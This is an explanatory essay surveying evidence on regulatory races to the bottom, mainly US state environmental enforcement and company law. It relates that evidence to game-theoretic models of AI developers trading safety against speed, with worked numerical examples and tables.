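# Does competition lower safety standards? Evidence on races to the bottom and what it implies for AI race models

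## What a race to the bottom is and how researchers test for one

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a standard in response to each other until all of them are below the level they would jointly prefer. The standard may be a pollution limit, a rule on child labor, or the amount of testing a company does before it sells a product. People have argued that competition has this effect on factories, company law, welfare payments and, more recently, artificial intelligence, where they worry that developers or governments competing to build powerful systems will skimp on safety. Since about 2000, economists and political scientists have developed fairly specific ways of testing whether it does.

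A race to the bottom differs from a race to the top, in which rivals raise a standard in response to each other. It also differs from regulatory chill, in which standards stay the same because each rival fears being the first to raise them. American child labor law in the early twentieth century is a good example of chill. Many states had passed restrictions, but progress slowed because the industrial North did not want its factories to leave for the South, where child labor was still legal. Congress ended the standoff with a floor, which is a minimum standard that a body outside the competition sets and enforces. The Supreme Court upheld this floor in 1941.

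A race to the bottom can occur among governments or among firms. Governments compete for investment, jobs and tax revenue, and may weaken their laws or enforce them less vigorously to attract firms. Firms compete for customers or to be first with a discovery or product, and may lower the standards they follow in their own work. Researchers developed the usual statistical tests to study governments, while formal models of an AI race mostly describe a contest to be first, so findings about governments don't automatically apply to AI. A firm that comes second to a patent may get nothing, whereas a state that loses one factory still has others. State officials also answer to voters who breathe the local air, while the people harmed by a firm's product may be strangers to the firm.

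### From company charters to a general theory

The French statesman Jacques Necker outlined the basic logic of a race to the bottom in labor conditions in 1788, according to *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022). The American vocabulary came from company law. A U.S. corporation gets its charter, the legal document that creates it, from a single state, where it need not do business. Charters bring states revenue, and New Jersey and Delaware relaxed many of their restrictions on corporations. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) traces complaints about this loosening back to 1904, when a critic saw state law heading "toward the lowest level of lax regulation". Justice Louis Brandeis gave the complaint its best-known form in the 1933 Supreme Court case *Liggett Co. v. Lee*. He wrote that states were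 advertising their wares to companies and that the race "was one not of diligence but of laxity".

In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary made this an academic argument, using Delaware as his main example. He argued that competition for corporate charters pushed states to write rules that favored managers at the expense of shareholders. He called the result a "race for the bottom" and asked for a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, replied that managers have reason to avoid states with bad law, because their company would find it harder to raise capital and its share price would fall, which invites a takeover. States therefore have reason to offer law that shareholders value, and Winter's side called this a race to the top.

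Swire points out that Cary and Winter both thought competition made company law laxer, but disagreed on whether laxer law was worse. Swire proposed calling a loosening of standards a "race to laxity" and a change for the worse a "race to undesirability". A race to the bottom in the full sense is both. Later empirical work mostly uses "race to the top" to mean that standards pull each other upward, whether or not higher is better, which is not what Winter meant by the term.

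Even the founding example is disputed. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argues that Delaware's chief competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. If Roe is right, the most famous race among states was largely not a race among states, because Delaware's lawmakers have had more reason to watch the federal government than rival states such as New Jersey.

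### A two-player example

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of machine, and each chooses a high or low standard of safety testing. If they choose the same standard, they split the market and each takes in 10. The high standard costs a firm 4. Each firm that chooses the low standard causes accidents that scare buyers away from both firms' machines, which costs each firm 3. If only one firm chooses the low standard, it can charge less and so takes 1 in revenue from its rival.

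If both test well, each earns 10 − 4 = 6. If both cut, each earns 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If only one cuts, it earns 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 and the other earns 10 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 2.

| Firm's own standard | Rival's standard | Profit when buyers go by price | Profit when buyers pay for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 | 6 |
| Low | High | 8 | 4 |
| High | Low | 2 | 6 |
| Low | Low | 4 | 4 |

In the column where buyers go by price, a firm that cuts testing gets 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 4 instead of 2 against a careless one. Each firm therefore cuts testing no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to test well doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*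 (Konisky 2007) describes an environmental version with the same structure, in which each state relaxes its rules to attract or keep mobile investment, although the states would be better off if none of them did.

If buyers can see how well each firm tests and care about it, a firm that is alone in testing well takes business worth 3 from its rival instead of losing business worth 1. The last column shows the payoffs with only this change. High testing earns 6 and low testing earns 4 regardless of what the rival does, so both firms test well without a regulator.

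Cutting saves a firm 4 and costs it 3 through its own accidents, a net gain of 1 before any buyers switch. Both firms therefore test well if business worth more than 1 moves to the careful firm, and both cut if less moves or if business moves to the cheaper firm. This calculation leaves out the 3 that a firm's accidents cost its rival, which is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. It also leaves out the harm to people the machines injure. The "level they would jointly prefer" in the definition refers only to the rivals' preference, and injured bystanders might well want a stricter level than either firm does.

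### Why low or falling standards are weak evidence

A state that inspects few factories, or fewer than it used to, is not necessarily in a race to the bottom. It may always have been lax because its voters care more about jobs than about clean air. Its neighbors may be lax for the same reason, without responding to one another. Enforcement may also have dropped for domestic reasons, such as a recession, a budget shortfall or a new governor. Konisky adjusts for all of these when studying American states, along with voters' ideology and the strength of the green lobby, measured roughly by membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

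Trends that coincide can also mislead researchers. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi show that labor practices declined in many countries during the same decades that the world economy became more integrated. That makes a race plausible, but they treat it as a broad correlation that still needs a causal test.

A standard may also have been too strict to begin with. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, discusses the national air quality standards that followed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. With a couple of minor exceptions, states never adopted tougher ones. Fear of driving away industry could explain this, but Oates prefers another explanation. The law told the federal Environmental Protection Agency to set the standards without regard to cost, and Oates thinks several were probably already so strict that further cleanup wasn't worth the cost. States may therefore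 have had good reason not to go further, even if they weren't competing for industry.

Theory does not settle whether competition makes standards too lax or too strict. Oates and the economist Robert Schwab built a model in which governments compete for factories and still choose the efficient level of pollution control. This result requires local governments that are small, ignore each other's strategies, and can tax residents and firms separately for the services each receives. If a town can raise money only by taxing mobile capital, it loses part of its school budget when a factory leaves, so it relaxes its pollution rules to keep the factory. Other variations of the model produce standards that are too strict. Millimet (2013), in *Environmental Federalism*, surveys this work and concludes that competition can leave standards inefficiently lax or inefficiently stringent, so only data can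 narrow the possibilities.

### The rival-response test

What distinguishes a race from an ordinary decline is that one actor's standard depends on another's. The usual test is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others:

y_i = ρ Σ w_ij y_j + controls

Here y_i is the standard in state i in a given year, and y_j is the standard in a rival state j. The weight w_ij is how much rival j matters to state i. The weights normally add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the rivals' standards. The coefficient ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how much the state's own standard moves with that average. If ρ is 0.5, a drop of 10 in the rivals' average goes with a drop of 5 at home. If ρ is zero, the state does not respond to its rivals. Researchers call a nonzero ρ strategic interaction, meaning that one actor's standard changes, in either direction,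 because a rival's standard changed.

Konisky applies this to 48 American states, mostly from 1985 to 2000. The standard is the number of inspections, or of enforcement actions, per regulated facility under three federal pollution laws. A state's rivals are the other states in its economic region, and rivals with larger populations get more weight. A separate constant for each state accounts for lasting differences in strictness between states, and one for each year accounts for changes that affect the whole country.

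The results depend heavily on which rivals a study includes, and there is no standard way to choose them. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi criticize an earlier study of labor standards for grouping exports into only ten categories, so that a seller of cork and wood products could count as a close competitor of a steel exporter. Rivals also influence each other. If Ohio reacts to Indiana while Indiana reacts to Ohio, a plain regression cannot separate the two effects, and a slump that hits both states at once can look like imitation. The common remedy is to predict each rival's standard from the rival's own characteristics, such as income and population density, and then test whether the state being studied responds to the predicted standard. This works only if those characteristics do not affect that state's standard in some other way.

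The size of ρ also matters, because it determines how far standards fall. Suppose two states respond only to each other, ρ is 0.5, and one cuts its inspections by 12 for reasons unrelated to the other. The second state responds with a cut of 6, the first cuts 3 more, and the cuts keep shrinking until the first state is down 16 in total and the second is down 8. When ρ is below one, the total decline is finite. Oates makes the related point that a race may exist but be short and inconsequential.

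A positive ρ does not show which way the race runs, because states that copy each other's improvements produce one too. Researchers therefore look for an asymmetric response, in which actors react to rivals that are laxer but not to rivals that are stricter. One way to do this is to give the two kinds of rival separate coefficients:

y_i = ρ_L Σ(laxer j) w_ij y_j + ρ_S Σ(stricter j) w_ij y_j + controls

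An invented example with three states shows why the split is necessary. State A carries out 50 inspections per 100 factories. Its rivals, B and C, each have a weight of 0.5. Last year B was laxer than A, with 40 inspections per 100 factories, and C was stricter, with 60. This year B drops to 30 and C rises to 70. The rivals' average stays at 50, so the simple regression predicts no change in A, whatever the value of ρ. The split version gives three different predictions.

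| Pattern | ρ_L | ρ_S | Effect of B's cut on A | Effect of C's rise on A | A's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | 0.6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 47 |
| Race to the top | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +3 | 53 |
| Response to both | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3 | +3 | 50 |

Other studies test for the same asymmetry in different ways. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, uses the gap between a state's enforcement and that of its competitors, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi count only the years in which a competitor's labor practices got worse. The asymmetry is also evidence against the rival explanation that states simply learn from their neighbors, since a state that is only learning has no obvious reason to learn just from the lax ones. These tests have produced conflicting results for American environmental enforcement, though the 35-year study by Konisky and Woods, *The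 Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, does find the asymmetry.

A regression could return a ρ near zero even though competition had lowered the standard. In the two-firm table, for example, cutting was the best choice whatever the rival did, so both firms would cut at once and neither would be responding to the other. A regression can also miss competition that involves more than one policy. Fredriksson and List (2002), in *Chasing the Smokestack*, warn that governments have several instruments for attracting investment and may respond to a rival's change in one by changing another. If a state responds to its neighbor's lax inspections with a tax break, a regression on inspections alone will not detect the competition.

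Regulatory chill is even harder to detect, because its effect is that a rule doesn't get passed. The legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin thought it impossible to prove empirically, since researchers would have to measure "the bell that does not ring". Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest inferring it indirectly. If states improve their standards when their main competitors do, then some states that left their standards unchanged probably did so because their competitors hadn't improved theirs. This inference assumes that there was domestic pressure for improvement all along and that fear of losing business was holding it back.

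Many American states have written this restraint into law by forbidding their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, finds that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws. Such a law makes the federal minimum the state's maximum as well, without necessarily weakening any existing limit.

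## What AI race models assume

Konisky and the others who tested for races among American states had years of inspection records. Nobody has a comparable record of a race to build powerful AI, so researchers have mostly relied on formal models. An AI race model is a simplified game in which competing AI developers or states trade safety against speed. Such a model can identify the conditions under which a competitor would benefit from cutting corners, but it can't show that any company is doing so. Older industries offer evidence on several of those conditions.

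### Two teams and a lead

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how well it would do in the race with no precautions, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

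The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if enmity is 1. *Racing to the Precipice* treats enmity as hostility between teams, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, where low enmity might just mean that being first to market brings little advantage.

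Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (the Greek letter delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, because its safety level is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes whenever

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

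The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e).

When Δ/e is below 1, the follower's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader would lose if it raised its safety level at all. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their choice alone.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would overtake it, because the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by losing. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower now gets nothing by losing, so it is willing to drop its precautions entirely, and the leader can stay ahead only if its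 safety is no higher than its lead.

The teams take these risks even though a disaster would also wipe out the winner's payoff. With an enmity of 1, a disaster leaves the losing team no worse off, because losing the race was already as bad for it as a disaster. A big enough lead removes the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a leader who is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard also holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

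### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues get their most surprising result by comparing teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by one point, so when µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

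If teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), and if that is above 1, everyone chooses total safety. The formulas for the other two cases are longer. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

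| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a dangerous outcome requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Still, which case is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Throughout the model, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but this result is hard to use as policy advice.

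Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question another part of the result. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the gap. They replace this with a probability:

chance that state i wins = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here k is a state's score, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a better score brings victory. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

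When capabilities are made public, some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are nearly level and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier only when decisiveness is high. They also cite the wartime race for the atomic bomb, when the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

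Some models also let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster, which would happen if both sides ended up running dangerous systems. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then partly a public good, and each state would prefer that the other provide it.

### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race. Developers need W rounds of work to reach a final prize B, and they share a smaller benefit b in every round. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. In the main version of the model, the unsafe developer bears all of this risk.

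Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

If the prize is large and near, the small benefits hardly matter. The payoffs are easiest to read in units of B/W, the prize divided by the rounds of safe work needed to reach it. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish s times faster but may lose everything, so they get (1 − p)s/2 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize and gets (1 − p)s, while the safe one gets roughly nothing. With s at 1.5 and p at 0.6:

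| Own conduct | Rival's conduct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.6 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.3 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and both developers end up with 0.3 when they could have had 0.5.

The result depends on the risk, p. Everyone does better with safe play if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 in this example. Imitation favors safe play only if its total payoff against the two kinds of rival is higher than that of unsafe play, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play spreads even though it leaves every developer worse off. Above 0.78, developers play safe without a regulator. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when p is below 0.33, because everyone gains from going fast.

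That last conclusion counts only the developers' payoffs. If a setback also hurt the public, a risk worth taking for the developers might not be worth taking overall. Han and colleagues check a version in which the race participants share the damage, and the boundaries don't move when the prize is near. With more than two developers, the range where unsafe play wins at everyone's expense grows, because it is more likely that at least one of them is careless and takes the prize.

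If the prize is very far off, the benefits earned along the way matter more than finishing first, so safe developers usually do better. Han and colleagues find a range in which developers are more cautious than is good for them.

### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

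In the model, firms can expect to gain from AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. An invented example shows why a firm might do this. Suppose a rival will build AGI regardless, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, including firms that stayed out. Without a catastrophe, AGI is worth 30 to whoever builds it first. A firm that joins has an even chance of being first, so if joining doesn't change the risk, it expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = −8. If it stays out, it expects −20. Joining is the better choice, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

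The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power or other inputs. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Firms in the model respond to their rivals' caution as well as their haste. According to an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school of two of the three authors, competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach.

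In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) also concludes that a race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

### Releasing now or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives speed a different role. Two firms already have a product, and each decides whether to release it now or spend a period testing it. The product may be unsafe, but a firm that releases it learns for certain whether it is and can then withdraw it. If one firm releases first and its rival enters later, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. An unsafe product does harm D to society, of which the firm pays only its liability L.

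A simple case shows how the result depends on the first mover's share, k. Suppose the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe, and that testing always reveals which. The market is worth 1 per period if the product is safe, and an unsafe product costs 5 in total liability. If both firms wait, each expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If both release now, together they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, so each expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 overall. If only one releases now, it expects −0.2 + 0.8k and the other expects 0.8(1 − k).

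| First mover's later share | Both wait | Release alone | Left behind | Both release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Either both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Both release |

At 80%, the firms are in a race to the bottom. At 70%, each firm waits if it trusts the other to wait and rushes otherwise. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At 60%, there is no race.

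Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. If testing is unreliable and the products are similar, a firm learns a lot by watching its rival's release, so each would like the other to go first. The two firms may then release less than would maximize their joint profit.

Choi and colleagues also separate the effects of competition from those of low liability. A single firm with no rivals would time its release correctly if its liability were D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of the firm's profit. If C is 2, the firm should be liable for a third of the harm. Two competing firms might still release too early under that rule, because liability doesn't remove the reward for going first.

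### When racing and pacing are both possible

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to advance, from 0 to 1, and can see and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

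In this model, the race has no finish line. Each firm either races at speed 1 or keeps pace with safety at speed g, and its profits grow at a rate of α (alpha) times its own speed minus β (beta) times its rival's. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. Profits then grow at 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race and at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if both pace, so pacing together is better for both if the disaster risk per unit of time is above 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, 2 × 0.5 = 1, so slowing down alone is better for it only if the risk is above 1.

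| Disaster risk per unit of time | General condition | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

In the middle range of risk, two firms with the same incentives could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would prefer that they both pace, so if they race, they are in a race to the bottom in the full sense. At low risk, the firms would not choose permanent pacing even if they could agree on it. Outsiders may still want them to slow down because the firms ignore harm to outsiders, but an agreement between the firms would not help with that.

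Hidden progress makes pacing harder in this model. If rivals see a new system only after it is deployed, a firm can build a lead before they react. Transparency therefore helps, though it often hurts in the Armstrong model. I think the difference comes mostly from timing.

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety the team gives up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep choosing as the race goes on, so each can punish the other for speeding up, provided it can detect the speed-up.

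### The prize or the shared danger

Firms in most of these models hurry because they want the prize and because they ignore part of the danger that their speed creates for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two reasons separately. In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs finish in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff.

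In the main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If Gan first removes the contest for the prize, over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest's share is smaller if the ignored danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements, so the resulting shares illustrate the model more than they describe the industry.

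Gan is also less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one lab setting an example. When a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every lab.

### A weak floor can lower safety

A binding rule has to be strong enough and apply to the right firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist firm that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The two firms share the revenue, which depends on both performance and safety. They are partners in a supply chain rather than competitors in a race, but the model still shows what a minimum safety standard can do.

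A simplified version of the model with only safety shows why the regulation can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, which the firms split equally, and a firm that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4 and holds only the specialist responsible. The generalist can stop adding safety, because the specialist must still meet the requirement. The generalist's profit rises from 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 to 0.2, while total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

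Suppose the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the finished product. Each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, up from 0.1875 without regulation, and safety doubles. Both firms gain because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire and can also benefit both firms in a broad class of games with costs of this kind, and that it backfires only when the floor is no higher than the safety level firms would have reached anyway.

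### Six assumptions

The usual argument that competition will make AI unsafe combines six assumptions:

1. Caution costs speed. Testing and other precautions use time, money or computing power that a developer could have spent on getting ahead.
2. The first takes most of the prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that this may be false for AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also point out that the race may never end, in which case firms compete to stay ahead rather than to finish.
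3. Rivals answer laxity with laxity. In most of the models this is a result of the payoffs rather than something the modelers put in by hand.
4. The market does not reward safety. Askell and colleagues note that customers who can judge safety will pay for it, but they expect most buyers to know little about how safe an AI system is.
5. Harm falls largely on others, so the developer doesn't count all of it.
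6. No effective floor exists to stop firms from cutting safety.

None of the models makes all six in their strongest form.

| Model | Caution costs speed | First takes most of the prize | Rivals answer laxity with laxity | Market does not reward safety | Who bears the harm | No effective floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | If enmity is high | Yes | Yes | All teams | Yes |
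| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes | If enmity is high | Yes | Yes | All states equally | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | If the prize is near | Some do, and others imitate success | Partly, since exposed firms lose sales | The careless developer, in the main version | Partly, since firms may be caught |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone, including firms that stay out | Yes, until they add policies |
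| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | No, once harm is visible | The firm up to its liability, then society | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | No, profits flow continuously | Depends on the equilibrium | Yes | Both firms | Yes |
| Gan | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | All labs | Yes, except under the common rule |
| Laufer and colleagues | No, it costs money | No | No | No | Not modeled separately | No |

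The models agree most about what developers give up by being careful and least about who bears the harm from a disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, the careless developer bears it, so developers become careful when the risk is high enough. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, everyone bears it, and firms may race even when they expect to end up worse off. The developer suffers in both models, but Han's developer can avoid the harm by being careful, while a firm in the other model remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a developer only to the extent that its own caution makes the disaster less likely.

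## How governments compete for industry through environmental rules

Researchers have most directly tested the assumption that rivals respond to lax standards by lowering their own in studies of American pollution control, where states enforce the same federal laws while competing for the same factories. The suspected mechanism is that a company choosing where to build finds it costs more to meet pollution rules in a strict state, so it goes to a laxer one or threatens to leave. Officials in the strict state want to keep the jobs and tax revenue, so they weaken the rules or enforce them less. If every state does this, the factories stay roughly where they were and the air gets dirtier everywhere.

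Governments may weaken environmental rules even if no company moves, because officials may give in to a threat to leave or act before anyone makes one. But the threat has to be believable. Konisky notes that pollution control is usually a modest part of production costs, and that a plant may depend on local workers, transport links or natural resources. Losing an employer also matters more to a small or struggling state than to a large one, and officials who weaken the rules can lose votes. In American National Election Study surveys from 1996 to 2000, people placed themselves on a scale from 1, for much tougher environmental regulation, to 7, for the view that existing rules were already too heavy a burden. The average answer was 3.23, slightly on the tougher side.

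Officials can also weaken a rule without a vote in the legislature by sending fewer inspectors. Suppose a factory saves $100,000 a year by ignoring a pollution limit and would pay a $400,000 fine if an inspector caught it. With a 30% chance of an inspection each year, its expected fine is $120,000, which is more than it would save, so it obeys. If the chance falls to 20%, the expected fine drops to $80,000 and the factory saves money by ignoring the limit.

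American states often have little choice but to compete this way, because Congress sets minimum standards and leaves much of the enforcement to them. The American Prospect (2001) describes a case in Virginia, where the press had reported that hog waste was flowing down a river into the Chesapeake Bay area. Federal environmental officials sued Smithfield Foods, the largest pork company on the East Coast, and accused Governor George Allen of enforcing national water pollution law too weakly. One worry was that Virginia would become a "pollution haven", a place that attracts dirty industry by being lax. But the case provides little evidence of whether Virginia was responding to other states.

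### When competition gives the right amount of pollution control

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) sets out the model mentioned earlier, in which competition for factories does no harm. In the model, many small localities make the same product and sell it in a national market. Capital moves freely to wherever it earns most after tax, while workers stay put. The residents of each locality are all alike, and none of its pollution drifts elsewhere. When more capital arrives, workers become more productive and their wages rise. Each locality chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution by majority vote.

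Localities in this model charge firms only for the public services they use, such as police and fire protection, which makes the net tax on capital zero. A higher tax would drive away so much capital that residents would lose more in wages than they gained in revenue. Each locality then tightens its pollution limit until a little more clean air is worth exactly the wages it costs. Those lost wages are also the full cost to society, so the locality's choice is efficient.

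An invented example shows what changes when a town taxes capital. Suppose the town can loosen its pollution limit in steps. Each step attracts one factory and adds $5 million in wages, which is a real gain in national output. The extra pollution causes $2 million of damage at the first step, $4 million at the second, $6 million at the third and $8 million at the fourth.

| Net tax per factory | Town's gain from each step | Steps the town takes | Pollution limit |
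|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $5 million | 2 | Efficient |
| $2 million | $7 million | 3 | Too lax |
| −$2 million (a subsidy) | $3 million | 1 | Too strict |

With a $2 million tax, the town gains $1 million from the third step. The country loses $1 million, because the extra wages don't cover the damage and another town would otherwise have collected the tax. If the town has to subsidize the factory instead, it refuses the second step, even though that step would be worth $1 million to the country.

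This model therefore predicts lax rules if localities tax capital on balance and strict rules if they subsidize it, and the evidence on which they do is mixed. Local choices also stop being efficient if residents differ, for example because some live on wages and others don't.

### Revesz and his critics

In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Revesz used this model to attack the main justification for federal minimum standards. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates the argument and answers his critics. Revesz argues that states sell firms the right to locate within their borders in exchange for accepting taxes and rules. Competition between sellers is good in most markets, so in his view anyone who thinks it harmful in this one should explain why. He accepts that states may sometimes act strategically and end up with bad rules. But he argues that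 those rules could be too strict as easily as too lax, and if they were too strict, the remedy would be a federal maximum rather than a minimum.

A uniform minimum can also be expensive. Oates cites a study of drinking water, where both the benefits and costs of treatment fall almost entirely on local people. Treatment costs far more per household in small systems. For the contaminants studied, households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year under a uniform national standard, and the benefits exceeded the costs only in the largest systems.

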